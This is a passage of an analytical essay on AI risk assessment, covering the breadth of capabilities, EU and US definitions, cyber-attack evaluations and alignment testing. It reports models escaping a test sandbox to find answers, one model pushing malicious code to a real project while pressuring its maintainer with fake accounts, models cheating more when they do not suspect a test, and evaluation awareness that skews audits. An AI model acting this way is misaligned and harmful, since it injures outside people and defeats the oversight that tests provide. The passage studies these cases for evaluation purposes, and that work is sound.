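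On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the previous model, K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of the new model trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its gain over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points).

The likely reason is that hacking has much in common with ordinary programming. Someone looking for a way into a program has to read the code, work out how it will handle unexpected input, and try things until one works. Programmers do the same when they look for bugs. Most of the new model's skill must have come from its further training, even without the material that Moonshot removed, because K3, the model it was built on, could solve only a third of the tasks. The result doesn't show that the new model learned to hack from nothing, though,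 since it started from K3 and Moonshot may have missed some relevant material.

Breadth makes it hard to remove one dangerous ability and leave the useful ones. AlphaZero doesn't pose this problem, because it could play chess indefinitely without learning anything about breaking into computers.

Breadth also lets one system carry out a whole plan. A fraudster may need to write a convincing letter, build a website, answer the victim's questions and move the money. A program that can do only one of these things leaves the rest to people, any of whom might refuse, make a mistake or go to the police.

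### Dangerous tools that do one thing

A system that works in only one domain can still be dangerous if that domain is dangerous. Biologists use programs related to AlphaFold to design new proteins. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used such programs to redesign known toxins, working only on computers, and found that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed many of the new versions. They helped improve the software before publishing.

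In an earlier example from chemistry, a drug company had a program that normally steered away from toxic molecules. Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) that when they made it look for toxic molecules instead, it generated 40,000 in under six hours, including a known nerve agent.

Hardly anyone would say that these programs think, and they have no plans of their own. They are dangerous because a malicious person might misuse their output. That person would still have to make the substance and use it, which can be harder than designing it. A broad system that could guide someone through those steps would make the narrow tool more dangerous, so the risks from narrow and broad systems can't always be assessed separately.

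Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) to grade systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence, where "intelligence" means how well a system performs its tasks. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A protein-structure program performs its task superbly but is neither general nor autonomous. Early chatbots were general but did little unless someone prompted them. Aguirre worries most about systems that are strong in all three respects, and he proposes stricter rules for systems that combine more of these traits.

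This is a sensible way to identify systems that could carry out a harmful plan without human help. It is less suited to the toxin-design tools, which, like AlphaZero, are strong in only one area. They differ from AlphaZero in their subject, so a regulator would also have to consider what each system is good at.

### Generality in European law

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose" models. It defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

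Because generality is hard to measure, the European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 that start from the amount of computation used in training. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication, and if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each word or piece of a word. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion words and pieces of words, therefore needs:

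6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

This is about seven times the threshold. But a large model doesn't qualify as general-purpose if it can do only a few things, because the definition depends on generality, and computation is only a guide to that. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) gives the examples of models specialised for transcription, enlarging images, weather forecasting and games. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) says that a model trained only to turn speech into text, or only to turn text into speech, may meet the threshold and still fall outside the definition. A guide by Dastra gives the example of a transcription model trained with 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold.

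Stricter rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, these are models with "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model in the calculation above is well below that threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and a company can contest the classification with evidence such as test results.

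Computation measures what went into a model, not what the model can do or how it works. On Chollet's measure, a system that needs more training to reach the same skill is less intelligent. The Act treats heavy training as a sign that a model is powerful. This is reasonable for a safety law, since a model that learns slowly may, with enough training, be just as dangerous as one that learns quickly. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation, so Article 51 provides for the Commission to change the threshold.

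The bigger gap is that the Act defines systemic risk as a risk from general-purpose models. Its systemic-risk rules therefore don't cover a narrow tool for designing proteins, however dangerous it is, though other laws may cover its use.

### An American bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would outlaw any system that met either of its two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers systems whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new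 federal agency had set rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, but that the bill has little chance in the present Congress.

*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, 2026) reports that the bill also outlaws systems with certain "precursor" traits. The article's main criticism is that the bill would criminalize existing AI. The first definition alone makes that criticism plausible, because a system could meet it by matching people in a broad range of domains, whereas Bostrom kept the word "superintelligence" for an intellect that *greatly exceeds* people in virtually every domain. Chen and colleagues think that language models had matched the general competence of an individual human by early 2026, so by their standard the bill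 bans models already in use. Someone who applied Toby Walsh's standard, which requires all human cognitive abilities, would conclude that it doesn't. A court would have to choose between such standards, and its choice could determine whether someone goes to prison.

The words about easy modification widen the ban further. OpenAI tripled a model's score on ARC Prize's games by changing two settings, so a system's tested abilities may be well below what a user could get from it. It makes sense for a safety law to allow for this, but doing so leaves developers less able to tell whether a model is legal.

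Neither the European nor the American definitions require a system to work in any particular way. The AI Act mentions models that learn from large amounts of data, but only as an example. Block's machine with stored conversations would be general enough for the European definition, if it counted as an AI model, but would fall below both computation thresholds because nobody had trained it. Lawmakers have good reason to leave mechanism out of their definitions, since victims suffer the same harm however the system works, and a court could seldom establish how a large model works. Mechanism could still serve as evidence, since under Article 51 evaluators should use "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", which could include examining a model's internal workings.

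### Two mistakes

A capable system can be dangerous even if it isn't "really" intelligent. Constantin recalls that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped from the closed environment where testers were running it and looked up a test's answers online. Even if K3 only recombines patterns from its training text, it was still able to escape.

Doubts about robustness are more relevant, because an unreliable system may fail to do what an attacker wants. But a system that fails most altered tests could still be a serious threat when the attacker can keep trying. If a program has a 5% chance of breaking into a network on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%.

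The opposite mistake is to treat one narrow feat as a sign of general danger. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov was no evidence that it could do anything except play chess. A feat by a general model is better evidence, because skills can carry over to similar tasks, as Kimi's programming skill did to hacking. Claude's part in Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore a reason to expect that it can help with other hard problems whose answers a computer can check, which may include finding flaws in software. It is a much weaker reason to expect that Claude could talk an employee into handing over a password.

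## What tests and inspection each tell a risk assessor

A risk assessor can decide whether a system is safe to release without settling whether it is intelligent. To learn about the system, she can test it on tasks or have researchers examine how it works. How much she learns from each depends on whether she wants to know what the system can do, what it tends to do, or how it will behave in conditions nobody has tried.

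### Why a success tells more than a failure

A program that breaks into a network is able to do so, whether it reasoned its way in or relied on thousands of partial rules. A failure is less conclusive, because the program may lack the ability or may have had bad luck, the wrong tools or unsuitable supporting software. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did much better on ARC Prize's games once OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning.

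In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that two AI models had broken into a simulated company network with strong defences. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) says both models got in without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had planted a weak path in some of its earlier networks, but not in this one. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, typically in about 15 hours and for $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. The network was new, so they can't have been repeating a solution they had seen in training.

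The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result shows that the model can get through good defences on its own when nobody is there to stop it, but not that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

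Suppose a different model had failed all 12 runs. A model with a 22% chance of getting in on each attempt would still fail 12 times in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.78^12 is about 0.05. So twelve failures would not rule out a model that gets in about once in every five attempts, which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. More runs would narrow the range of plausible success rates, but they would not show what the model could do with better tools or instructions.

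Careful testers limit their negative results to what they observed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier evaluation, concluded that the abilities observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular and AISI used different targets, so both may be right, but anyone who took the earlier result as proof that Astra could not beat strong defences would have been wrong about Zero Energy. Before Astra's release, OpenAI likewise said that it could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber ability, which a model reaches if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. AISI later said its results supported that rating for both Astra models.

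### Whether it will

Propensity is what a system tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* notes that alignment tests must determine whether models will actually misbehave when they get the chance. This is harder to test than ability. A learner driver who reverses neatly round a corner in front of an examiner has shown that she can do it. Keeping to the speed limit during the test is much weaker evidence of how fast she will drive when no examiner is present.

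In July 2026, AISI was running a test in which models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The models had access to the real internet, and AISI had turned off their safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a mistake in the instructions made some runs seem impossible to solve legitimately, but Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs without that mistake.

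Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated. If it had simply misunderstood its situation, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They took the model's summary of its own work from just before the attack, inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

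After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But its rate of attack did not fall. Even with all 16 edits, it carried on with the attack in all 25 runs. With an additional section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still did so in three of 25.

An assessor who had only interviewed Mythos 5 would have been reassured. Its answers showed that it could recognise the harm, but it did not act on that recognition in the middle of a long task. Some models can similarly define a rhyme scheme and then break it in the next line. Six of the seven models in this comparison showed the same gap, often attacking in circumstances where they said that an attack would do harm. The result depended partly on the question, however. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

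### Two kinds of zero

Järviniemi and colleagues then gave eight models 100 varied scenarios, again simulated, and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why the models sometimes didn't try.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
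| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but an assessor should not treat them alike. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw no workable way to attack, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go ahead. Limited ability can therefore produce a good behaviour score. The models' stated reasons are imperfect evidence of why they acted, since Claude has given a false account of how it adds, but here they affect the forecast.

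### When a model suspects a test

The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to recognise the exercise as a test of alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the better behaviour came from real improvement and how much came from suspecting a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

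The same difficulty affects Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing, it used files or passwords from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. Good behaviour during a test shows how the model acts when it thinks it might be in a test, and most of its work will not look like one.

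An informal experiment suggests how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 but with stronger safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers only one artificial task.

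Suppose a model cheats on 7% of the tasks it identifies as possible tests and 34% of other tasks. Suppose also that it identifies nine out of ten tests this way, but only one out of twenty real jobs.

In tests: (0.9 × 7%) + (0.1 × 34%) = 9.7%

In real jobs: (0.05 × 7%) + (0.95 × 34%) = about 33%

The test would understate the problem by more than a factor of three, and running it a thousand more times would not help.

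Suspicion can also make a model behave worse in a test than it would elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, which they were, so its 32% may be too high. But assessors can't dismiss bad behaviour just because a model says that its situation is simulated, since Mythos 5 had called its targets simulated when they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says this. Bad behaviour in a test is therefore stronger evidence about a model's propensities than good behaviour is.

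### Training for the test

A developer can also improve a model's test score without improving its behaviour elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained an older Claude model directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour. Its score on that test improved, but its results on separate audits did not.

Less direct training worked better. The test put the model in fictional dilemmas. Training it to advise people about ethical dilemmas, which is quite a different task, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training models on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training them on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why.

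Two models might get the same good score, one because it had learned to handle the kind of case in the test and the other because it had learned something that also applies to other kinds. To interpret the score, an assessor needs to know what the developer trained the model on, or to try the model on something quite unlike the test.

### What inspection adds

Inspection might tell those two models apart, and it can already help detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested, which may not appear in its output. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos 5.2 and described the results in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. cheema (2026) explains the method in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour.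 A judge then scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a definite choice.

Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An assessor learns from this that she should discount a large part of the audit, but not by how much, because, as cheema complains, the system card has little or nothing on whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or how strongly. One way to find out would be to suppress the internal pattern for "this is a test", rerun the same scenarios and count the misbehaviour. Researchers did something similar when they replaced Texas with California inside an earlier Claude model, which changed its answer.

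Anthropic's own interpretability researchers are cautious about how far good behaviour extends. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, first author of the study that included the Texas experiment, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits Mythos 5, which had apparently learned to give the right answer about harming people but not to act on it during a difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest the same explanation, though they would need details of the model's training to confirm it.

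There are good reasons to doubt that inspection will soon be able to certify a model as safe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that researchers can't measure how well such a detector works without examples in which they know whether a model was being deceptive, and that they don't yet have the examples they need. Barez and colleagues warn that the task may also get harder as models grow. An assessor who wants assurance needs to know that something is absent, but inspection, like tests of ability, is better at showing that something is present. If researchers find a pattern and show that it affects what the model does, they know it is there, but if they find nothing, they may have looked in the wrong way, as they did when they first used simple probes to look for the board in the Othello network.

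So far, models' behaviour has changed developers' minds more than inspection has. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of what models had done in cybersecurity tests. Some behaviour appears only with longer use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that an earlier model's most worrying behaviour emerged only after Anthropic's staff began using it, and concludes that tests before release are necessary but can't provide most of the assurance.

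### Judging one result

Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.3% in AISI's scenarios. AISI ran each of the 100 scenarios three times, so the model tried to deliver malicious code once in 300 runs.

The low score gives the assessor no reassurance about Mythos 5.1's ability. The model mostly held back because an attack would be harmful or out of bounds, not because it saw no way to carry one out. Anthropic also found that its cyber skills matched or exceeded those of Mythos 5. The assessor should assume that it can do whatever Mythos 5 did, though neither model's score shows that an attack would have worked, because a simulator supplied all the responses.

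The assessor may conclude that Mythos 5.1 is much less inclined than Mythos 5 to attack outsiders in scenarios like these, at least when it may suspect a test. To learn more about its behavior when it doesn't suspect one, she could exclude every run in which it voiced a suspicion. If that left 60 runs, including the one attack, the rate would be 1.7%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 8%. Inspection could help by identifying any of the 60 runs in which the model suspected a test without saying so.

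She has reason to be cautious about new conditions. When Anthropic rebuilt scenarios from other security incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 31–33% of cases, down from 82%, according to Security Affairs' *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*. The two sets of tests counted different things, but 0.3% and almost a third are too far apart for her to treat either as *the* rate at which Mythos 5.1 misbehaves. If someone proposes to give it a long, difficult job with access to the internet, she should not rely on the 0.3%, and should approve the job only if other safeguards would stop any harmful action the model tried.
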